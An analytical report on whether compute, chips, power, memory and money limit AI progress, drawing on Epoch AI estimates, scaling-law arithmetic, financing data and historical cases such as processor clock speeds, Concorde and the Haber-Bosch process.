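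Under the scaling law, a new design's advantage can grow with compute. Suppose, ignoring the floor, that loss falls as C^(−0.08) with an old design and as C^(−0.10) with a new one. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The new design's advantage therefore grows as C^0.25, which is about 1.8-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with fixed hardware gets only the advantage the design has at that scale.

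This also makes past rates of progress a poor guide to future ones. Gundlach and colleagues find that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, seem to gain 63% in efficiency every year over LSTMs as training runs grow, but have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, with no yearly gain. Steady progress against an old baseline can therefore come from using one good idea at ever larger scales.

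The study's largest transformers had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. However, another small-scale experiment also found slow progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they give about a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below the sixfold-a-year estimate for leading models, though companies also have methods they don't publish.

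Patel and Han think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. For example, new methods stabilized training for models that would otherwise have been too large to train. This kind of software makes buying more hardware worthwhile, but it doesn't help a developer who can't buy any.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company tests its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. Most of the gain remains at the smaller scale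 because compute grew only threefold between the two models, a far narrower range than in the comparison between LSTMs and transformers.

If hardware stayed fixed and the same proportion of a sixfold yearly gain survived, measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithms would still improve about 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, reaching 1,000 times the effective compute would take five years instead of 3.9 years. Davidson's reply does not cover methods that look useless in small experiments, which a developer without much compute might never discover. He asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would show how large the effect is.

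### Whether researchers can replace research compute

Finding better algorithms takes compute too, since researchers have to train models to test their ideas. If a shortage of chips limits experiments, adding more researchers may not make up for it. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether it would.

The estimates come from models that differ in what they assume research needs. In the first, which found compute and staff to be strong substitutes, research needs raw compute, and skilled researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. In the second, which found that the two could hardly replace each other, research needs experiments close to the size of the latest models:

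number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x allows for learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000.

The choice matters most if AI systems become able to do all of a researcher's work. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu describe the process with this equation:

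yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects further progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. If labour can replace compute, research effort grows along with A, and progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating when φ + λ is above 1. If it can't, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, and progress keeps accelerating only when φ alone is above 1. With a φ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6, progress would keep accelerating only if labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because even an unchanging team of human researchers would then produce explosive growth.

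The first model has better data behind it, but it fails a test. If raw compute were what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. The assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute weakens the second model more than the first. It fixes the ratio of the two, so the number of experiments can vary in the data only through x. The estimate is therefore little evidence of what happens when a company can run more or fewer experiments.

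Even if the second model is right, a hardware limit would not stop algorithmic progress. If the chip supply stopped growing, training runs would too, so a company that kept dividing its chips the same way could run as many near-full-scale experiments as before. But it would lose most of the benefit of adding researchers, whether human or AI.

### AI that does research or designs chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labour, experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks, so AI agents that relieve the labour bottleneck can still run short of compute for the other three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI labour might replace human labour in research, but it leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its results don't show whether AI labour would get around a hardware limit.

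In an early practical example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found improvements that reduced a language model's training time by only 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the whole field makes a gain of that size about every two days.

AI companies have used agents much more since then. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by OpenAI's researchers at the prices an outside customer would pay. This shows how much AI labour goes into research rather than how many discoveries result. If use kept doubling every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Even if cheaper tokens accounted for most of that growth, the agents would soon compete with experiments for chips.

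METR tried to measure the results directly at Anthropic, using internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its compute. Several years of both measurements could show whether AI labour is replacing research compute or using more of it.

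Choosing training data may be the easiest research to automate. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that an agent could train models on different selections of text and see which works best. Each comparison still takes compute, but the agent could run many small ones. The results might not carry over to large models, which Patel and Han expect to benefit less from careful filtering.

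AI could also loosen hardware limits by designing chips that get more out of each wafer, as Nvidia's engineers did with Blackwell. But factories that are already short of capacity have to make the new chips before anyone can use them. Better algorithms spread faster because they can often run on chips that companies already own.

### Cheaper AI can increase demand for hardware

More efficient algorithms don't necessarily reduce the need for chips and power. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people had found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons effect.

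Whether it happens depends on the elasticity of demand, d, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If better algorithms make a task g times cheaper, people use it g^d times as much. Each use needs 1/g as much hardware, so the total hardware required is multiplied by g^(d−1). The table shows the result of a sixfold gain in efficiency.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in use | Change in hardware required |
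|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 0.4 times |
| 1 | 6 times | no change |
| 1.5 | 15 times | 2.4 times |

Recent evidence suggests an elasticity above 1. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Yet Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply. But better models and new kinds of use would have raised demand even at constant prices, so these trends don't give a value for d.

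The Jevons effect is a good reason to doubt that software will end the shortages of chips and electricity. Better algorithms still help, since in the last row of the table 2.4 times the hardware does 15 times the work. But the effect makes research more expensive for a company with a fixed number of chips, because the more customers will pay for answers, the more revenue the company gives up whenever it uses those chips for an experiment.

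## All the limits together: growth so far, growth still possible and the limit on money

If cheaper AI increases demand for hardware, it matters how fast the total supply of hardware can grow, whichever input is scarcest at the time. The claim that money only moves bottlenecks implies that the supply grows slowly however much companies spend. The boom has lasted about four years, long enough to test this implication.

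### From packaging to power to wafers

The first bottleneck, in 2023, was packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 152,000 of its main AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, 466,000 in the fourth quarter, and more than 1.2 million in the fourth quarter of 2024. All of these chips needed advanced packaging, so packaging output must have grown about eightfold in less than two years.

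In 2024 and 2025, buildings with enough power increasingly became the hardest thing to find, as xAI learned in Memphis. In 2026 the worst shortages were of wafers and memory. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers that the company had no extra wafers and blamed the makers of chipmaking tools. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects a shortage in 2027 so bad that "even money can't buy goods", and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

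The sequence isn't strict. In 2024, Epoch AI still named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main constraints on chips, and packaging is scarce again now. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, is short of packaging, optical parts and circuit boards as well as wafers, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). But high prices also attract new suppliers. TSMC doesn't make memory chips, but it has begun planning an advanced type at Nvidia's request, according to a press report quoted in Parekh's *AI* (2026).

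Meanwhile, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in its sales.

The computing power of the largest single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and the largest in May 2026 had 760,000. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million, which implies slightly slower growth, doubling about every eight months.

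### What the extra spending bought

Epoch AI has estimated chip sales by type up to the end of 2025. These estimates can be used to separate the effect of spending more from the effect of better chips. The table shows total sales for each year in 2025 dollars, and each multiple is relative to the year before.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
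|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 1.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |

If money only reallocated a fixed supply, the last column would stay close to 1. Instead, buyers spent 63% more in 2025 than in 2024 and got about three times as much computing power. (Epoch AI uses one price for most chips throughout, so it would miss some price increases, but these would have to be enormous to explain a threefold gain.)

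Extra spending accounts for less than half of the growth in 2025, though. Most came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which do more per dollar and might well have arrived even with smaller budgets. Some of the rest left other industries short of memory, as Howell (2026) describes in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

Chips that have been sold may also not be in use yet. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but only 12 to 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A widening gap would suggest that chips were piling up for lack of power. But at the cloud company CoreWeave, at least, the time between delivery and use fell during 2025 from about three months to a matter of weeks.

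The reason growth has slowed since 2023 is less clear. Chip spending tripled in 2024 but rose by only 63% in 2025, either because buyers had reached the amount they wanted to spend or because suppliers had no more chips to sell. Sales figures look the same in both cases because they don't include demand that suppliers couldn't meet.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: power, chips, data and latency. For each, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the share one developer could get, and converted this into the largest training run the developer could finish in two to nine months.

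The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the run needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that again, and runs to last three times as long:

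27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts and compared it with the likely supply. It expected American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 of the 90 going to uses other than AI. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it needed.

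For chips, the central estimate was that developers could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to training, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Each chip would have to run at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed for a little over four months to reach that total.

The data limit is the least certain. The web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected this to grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the amount of usable data. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 0.3D², so the compute of the largest possible run grows with the square of the available data, which magnifies any uncertainty about the data.

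| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chips as the second. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, an increase about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

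In Epoch AI's pessimistic case, a developer could get only 2 gigawatts across all its sites. It could still train a model with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 400 times as much as the largest runs of 2024. Training compute would then grow about 2.7-fold a year for six years, so growth would slow but not stop. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for runs this large.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

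Epoch AI gave money more attention in its 2025 update, *AI in 2030*. It again found no physical limit that would stop scaling before 2030, provided investment kept growing. It expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion. It listed a change in investors' mood among the most likely reasons for a slowdown, alongside shortages of chips and energy.

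The update also explained how training runs could grow four- to fivefold a year while the total supply grew only 2.3-fold. A single run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity, so runs could still take a larger share. At those rates the share would roughly double every year, and in about three and a half years it would reach the 26% that the 2024 study allowed for one company's run. After that, the largest runs could grow only as fast as the total supply.

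Supply has since grown faster than either forecast assumed. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. American AI data centres had about 15 gigawatts of capacity by the end of that year, half of what the 2024 study expected for 2030. The predicted order of the limits has proved less accurate, because in 2026 wafers and memory have been at least as scarce as power.

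Not all the leading developers have used the extra supply for ever larger training runs; Anthropic's have been modest. The 2024 forecast was about how large a run could be, so nobody has tested it yet.

Tim Dettmers's forecast is easier to check. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling would last one or two more years. A year has now passed and scaling has continued, so the one-year estimate was wrong. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. The largest data centre in December 2025 had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2, which was due to pass the equivalent of a million H100s in July.

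The two-year version runs to the end of 2027, and Wall Street's expectations fit it well. The consensus forecast collected by Vanguard is that large cloud companies' capital expenditure will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending were flat and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the capacity added each year would be only about 1.5 times that added the year before.

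But analysts' forecasts have been much too low before. Their consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). So a forecast of flat spending three years ahead is weak support for Dettmers's argument.

### Taking compute from other users

A developer can also grow by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta owned about another third, but their AI labs probably used only half of that.

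If the three labs took over all AI compute, they would have three to five times as much as they have now, equal to about one more year of growth at OpenAI's recent rate of fourfold a year. They would also have to outbid everyone else who uses it, including companies that run open models, biologists, robot makers and Instagram, which uses it to choose what people see.

Epoch AI gives an example of how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing faster than the total supply of AI compute. Suppose they together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it in about three and a half years.

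In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal was almost entirely a reallocation of computing capacity, and factories made no extra chips because of it, at least not immediately. But the rent gives SpaceX, xAI's owner, money to expand Colossus 2, so a transfer can pay for new capacity later.

### Demand for tokens

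Such prices make sense if customers want more AI than the chips can supply. In May 2026 Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Those chips provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. For each kind of request, Sevilla used either the time needed for arithmetic or the time needed to move data, whichever was longer, and adjusted the results to match 111 measured runs.

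The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read. For every 1,000 tokens of output:

| Input per request | Output from all the Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second |

Sevilla estimated that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for supply. The ratio of demand to supply therefore rises about 2.9-fold a year. Under the high estimate, demand would overtake supply around the middle of 2027 if requests are short, but was already eight times supply at the end of 2025 if they are long. Under the low estimate with short requests, demand would not catch up until 2030.

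The demand figures are rough because they mix tokens from large and small models, and because changing prices affected how many tokens people used. But there were other signs of a shortage in 2026. GPU rental prices rose by about 30%. Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

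In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Benedict Evans considers the shortage temporary. He attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand from one use, software development, and points out that a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way. He could be right about 2026, but coding also needs the longest inputs, and Sevilla found that capacity is lowest for those.

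In a shortage, Sevilla expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. Those who could pay more would get the best models first, and the higher prices would help pay for more chips.

### When AI would take 10% of world output

The investment itself may be the input that runs out. If the amount of new computing power grows by a factor c each year and performance per dollar by a factor p, spending has to grow by c / p:

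2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68

Spending therefore has to rise by about 68% a year just to keep capacity growing at its recent rate. Actual spending has been growing at close to that pace. Chip spending rose 63% in 2025, and the large cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by 70% a year.

Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. The table starts from 1% at the end of 2026 and assumes the world economy grows by 3% a year after inflation. The second and third rows use the two ends of Epoch AI's range for performance per dollar. The last row shows what would be needed if the whole industry had to match OpenAI's recent fourfold growth in capacity.

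| Growth in new capacity | Gain in performance per dollar | Growth in spending | 2% of world output | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 49% | 68% | mid-2028 | early 2030 | late 2031 |
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 51% | late 2028 | early 2031 | early 2033 |
| 2.5-fold | 36% | 84% | early 2028 | late 2029 | end of 2030 |
| 4-fold | 49% | 168% | late 2027 | late 2028 | mid-2029 |

These dates are probably a little late, because the calculation applies the improvement in chips to all spending, but buildings and power plants don't become 49% better value every year.

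The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so if AI took 10% of world output, it would take two-fifths of all investment. That is physically possible, but it would leave less for factories, houses and roads unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth could continue only with that faster economic growth. So the spending limit may arrive a few years before the physical ones, most of which still leave room for growth in 2030.

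Forecasts for 2027 already put spending growth below 68%. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to raise their capital expenditure by 60% to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. At the usual gain in performance per dollar, that would increase new capacity about 2.4-fold. Vanguard's consensus implies an increase of about 2.1-fold.

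### The revenue needed to pay for it

If all the equipment lasts five years and investors want to recover their money plus a return of 8.5% a year, every dollar spent has to bring in about 25 cents a year after paying for electricity and staff.

Each year's total bill depends on the last five years of spending. If spending has grown by 68% a year, the earlier years were much smaller, so the bill is 58% of the current year's spending. If spending is now $1 trillion a year, AI would have to earn about $580 billion. If spending then stayed at $1 trillion, the bill would keep rising for years as larger purchases replaced the small early ones, and would level off at about $1.27 trillion, more than twice what it was when growth stopped.

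The leading labs earn far less than that. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Their revenue doesn't have to cover all of the spending, which also supports advertising and ordinary cloud services. If it did, their combined $72 billion would reach the required $1.27 trillion around the end of 2028 if it tripled each year, the rate used in *AI in 2030*, or around the middle of 2030 if it doubled each year.

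At 5% of world output, the bill would be about 2.9% of everything the world produces, and at 10% it would be about 5.8%. AI could be worth that much if it did a substantial part of the world's paid work, but its developers might not collect the money. Evans expects them to become "low-margin commodity infrastructure providers". Customers would then keep most of the benefit, and investors might not recover their costs.

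### Cash and borrowing

Until 2026 the large cloud companies could pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses produced. That cash has been growing by about 23% a year, far more slowly than their capital expenditure. If the trends measured by Epoch AI continue, total capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will exceed the cash their businesses produce around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending was the first to exceed its cash, followed by Amazon's, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028. The Next Web reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

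All five companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. But to keep raising their spending at this rate, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. The rating agency S&P expects six companies, including SpaceX, to spend more than they take in in both 2026 and 2027, and not to recover until 2029, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

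Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI infrastructure. In November 2025, Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced a $50 billion plan to build infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs.

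The terms of the chip loan are a reason for more caution about later years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Only $4.5 billion, or 13% of the money, came from investors without this promise, who rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. They get their money back last and wanted 8.5% interest.

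Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that could take nearly $700 billion of debt. Broadcom can't credibly guarantee most of that, particularly because a slump that stopped the labs from paying would also reduce its own sales. So lenders would have to take on far more of the risk.

Smaller companies may run into the limit on money sooner. In its account of a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information describes capital, not compute, as the emerging main bottleneck. Such companies have no income from a search engine or online shop to pay for their data centres, so a shortage of money can constrain them in 2026 as much as a shortage of memory constrains Google.

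### If compute grows more slowly

In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI saw no reason to expect progress to stop if investment levels off. Companies would still buy chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could train new models on the compute they had.

Suppose new capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then stays flat while performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. If no chips wore out, the world's stock of compute would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. After three years it would be about five times as large, compared with 16 times if capacity had kept growing at its old rate.

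The effect on a leading developer could be larger, because its compute has been growing faster than the industry's. If that growth slowed from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, multiplying its compute by any given amount would take 3.4 times as long. Better algorithms would reduce the delay. If they made compute six times as effective each year, a given gain in effective compute would take about 45% longer. If they doubled its effectiveness each year, the gain would take nearly twice as long.

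Those figures assume that algorithms will keep improving as fast as before. Slower growth in compute could slow that improvement, while AI that automates research could speed it up.

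## Earlier technologies that met physical limits

AI companies have not yet reached most of the physical limits that pessimists expect to stop them. The history of industries that have reached their own limits shows what spending achieved and how long it took.

### Processor speed after 2004

Computing met a physical limit about twenty years ago. A processor works in step with a clock, and for decades manufacturers made processors faster mainly by speeding up the clock. Intel's clock speeds rose more than 750-fold in 25 years, from 5 megahertz in the 8088 in 1979 to 3.8 gigahertz in the Pentium 4 in 2004, according to Gruener in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That is about 30% a year. Intel then cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because its heat would have required awkward cooling, according to Markov (2014) in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*.

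Earlier processors had mostly escaped this problem thanks to a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains how it works. Suppose engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by k, which was usually about 1.4. Then k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, each can switch k times as often, and each switch uses 1/k³ as much energy. The heat from each square millimetre is multiplied by:

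k² × k × 1/k³ = 1

A new generation could therefore have twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without getting hotter.

The rule failed when engineers could no longer lower the voltage, which *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates to around 2006. Lowering the voltage at which a transistor switches on makes it leak more current when it is off. In ordinary transistors at room temperature, each tenfold cut in leakage takes at least 60 millivolts, a fundamental limit set by thermal motion. A chip's power rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so once the voltage stopped falling, faster clocks made chips hotter.

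Heavy investment in new chip factories did not restore the earlier growth in processor speeds. The industry's roadmap had predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but Markov reports that processors of that generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) puts the limit in 2022 at 5 to 6 gigahertz. If speeds had kept rising by 30% a year, they would have passed 400 gigahertz by then.

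Manufacturers responded to the limit on processor speed by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. The National Research Council found that the speed of a single processor had grown about 100-fold per decade until 2004, and expected it to grow only about twofold per decade after that. It warned that growth in computing would end unless programmers learned to divide programs among many cores, which nobody knew a general way to do. Neural networks turned out to suit parallel chips well because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, which are easy to divide. An H100's clock runs at less than 2 gigahertz, about half the speed of the 2004 Pentium 4, yet the chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

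The physical limit on cooling a processor with air was also higher than it seemed. The council put it at 130 watts, but manufacturers later sold air-cooled servers with 700-watt H100s. Data centre owners will pay for large fans, and now for liquid cooling, which few people would want in a home computer.

*The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) applied a similar argument to AI. Over twenty years, arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold, but the speed of ordinary memory had grown only 30-fold. If developers would accept at most a doubling of the time spent moving data, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

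By the end of 2024, the largest training runs used about 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The calculation was one of several scenarios, and Constantin also described ways to avoid its outcome. One was high-bandwidth memory, which cost $120 a gigabyte compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. AI companies paid the higher price and also bought more chips, each with its own memory, so their total memory speed grew with the number of chips.

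### Airliner speed after Concorde

Airlines did not find a similar way around the limits on speed. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would cruise at about twice the speed of sound. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) traces the project through government archives. Its estimated cost to the public rose from £170 million in 1962 to more than £1,700 million, partly because of inflation, devaluation and repeated redesigns.

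Concorde worked, but almost no airlines wanted to buy it. British ministers heard in 1962 that the manufacturers might sell up to 170 aircraft. By 1967, 16 airlines had reserved 74 places in the delivery queue, but the head of the British manufacturer called these reservations "phoney orders". Pan American gave up its reservations in January 1973, and the market collapsed. The manufacturers built 16 production aircraft, and the two governments in effect gave 14 of them to British Airways and Air France.

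An airliner can fly at twice the speed of sound, as Concorde did, but physics makes it expensive. Half of Concorde's maximum weight was fuel and only 6% was passengers and cargo, compared with about 20% for a Boeing 747. Flying at three times the speed of sound would have heated the aircraft's skin too much for aluminium, so the designers would have needed steel and titanium.

Engineers also could not remove the sonic boom, which Owen calls "an insurmountable fact of nature". Concorde avoided the problem by flying below the speed of sound over land, which ruled out many profitable routes. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, adding a legal limit to the physical one. The ban was still in force when Concorde retired in 2003. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American aviation regulator proposed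 replacing the ban with a noise standard.

Modern airliners fly at roughly the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Governments paid for the development of a supersonic airliner, but supersonic travel remained expensive, and most passengers preferred a lower fare to saving three hours.

### Nitrogen for crops

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that by about 1931 the world's farmers would no longer be able to grow enough wheat. Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb, and much of the nitrogen fertilizer came from nitrate deposits in Chile, which Crookes expected to run out within decades. But he also pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen, and called on chemists to find a way to use it.

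Fritz Haber did this by combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are bound so strongly that nitrogen hardly reacts with hydrogen at ordinary temperatures. Heating the gases speeds up the reaction but also makes ammonia break down again. High pressure increases the yield of ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, which take up less space. Haber combined heat and a pressure of nearly 200 atmospheres with a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up. In 1909 his apparatus made about 125 millilitres of liquid ammonia an hour.

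The German company BASF paid to turn this into an industry. Carl Bosch's engineers had to design new reactors because hot hydrogen made ordinary steel brittle. Haber's best catalyst, osmium, was far too rare, so their colleagues tested thousands of catalysts until they found a cheap one based on iron. BASF's first plant opened in 1913 and could make about 30 tonnes of ammonia a day, roughly 15,000 times the output of Haber's apparatus.

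The solution reached the factory 15 years after Crookes's warning and only four years after it was demonstrated in the laboratory. About half of the world's population now depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen. Synthetic production replaced the shortage of nitrate with a need for energy, since making ammonia takes more than 1% of the world's energy supply. Nitrogen output still grew far beyond what Chile's mines could have provided.

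### Transistor density and rising research effort

The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. Engineers had to get round several apparent limits to keep it going. Markov gives the example of lithography with 193-nanometre light. According to a simple formula, this light should not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres, but manufacturers used it for the 45-nanometre generation and several later ones. They distorted the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

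This took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe growth with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Doubling the transistor density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of researchers doubled roughly every ten years while density kept growing at about the same rate, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate must have fallen by almost 7% a year.

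Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for measuring progress. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling will add that many times more density than the first did. Measured by density added instead of percentage growth, researchers have become more than a million times as productive. Both calculations are correct, and which one matters for AI depends on whether users value each doubling of compute equally or each extra unit equally.

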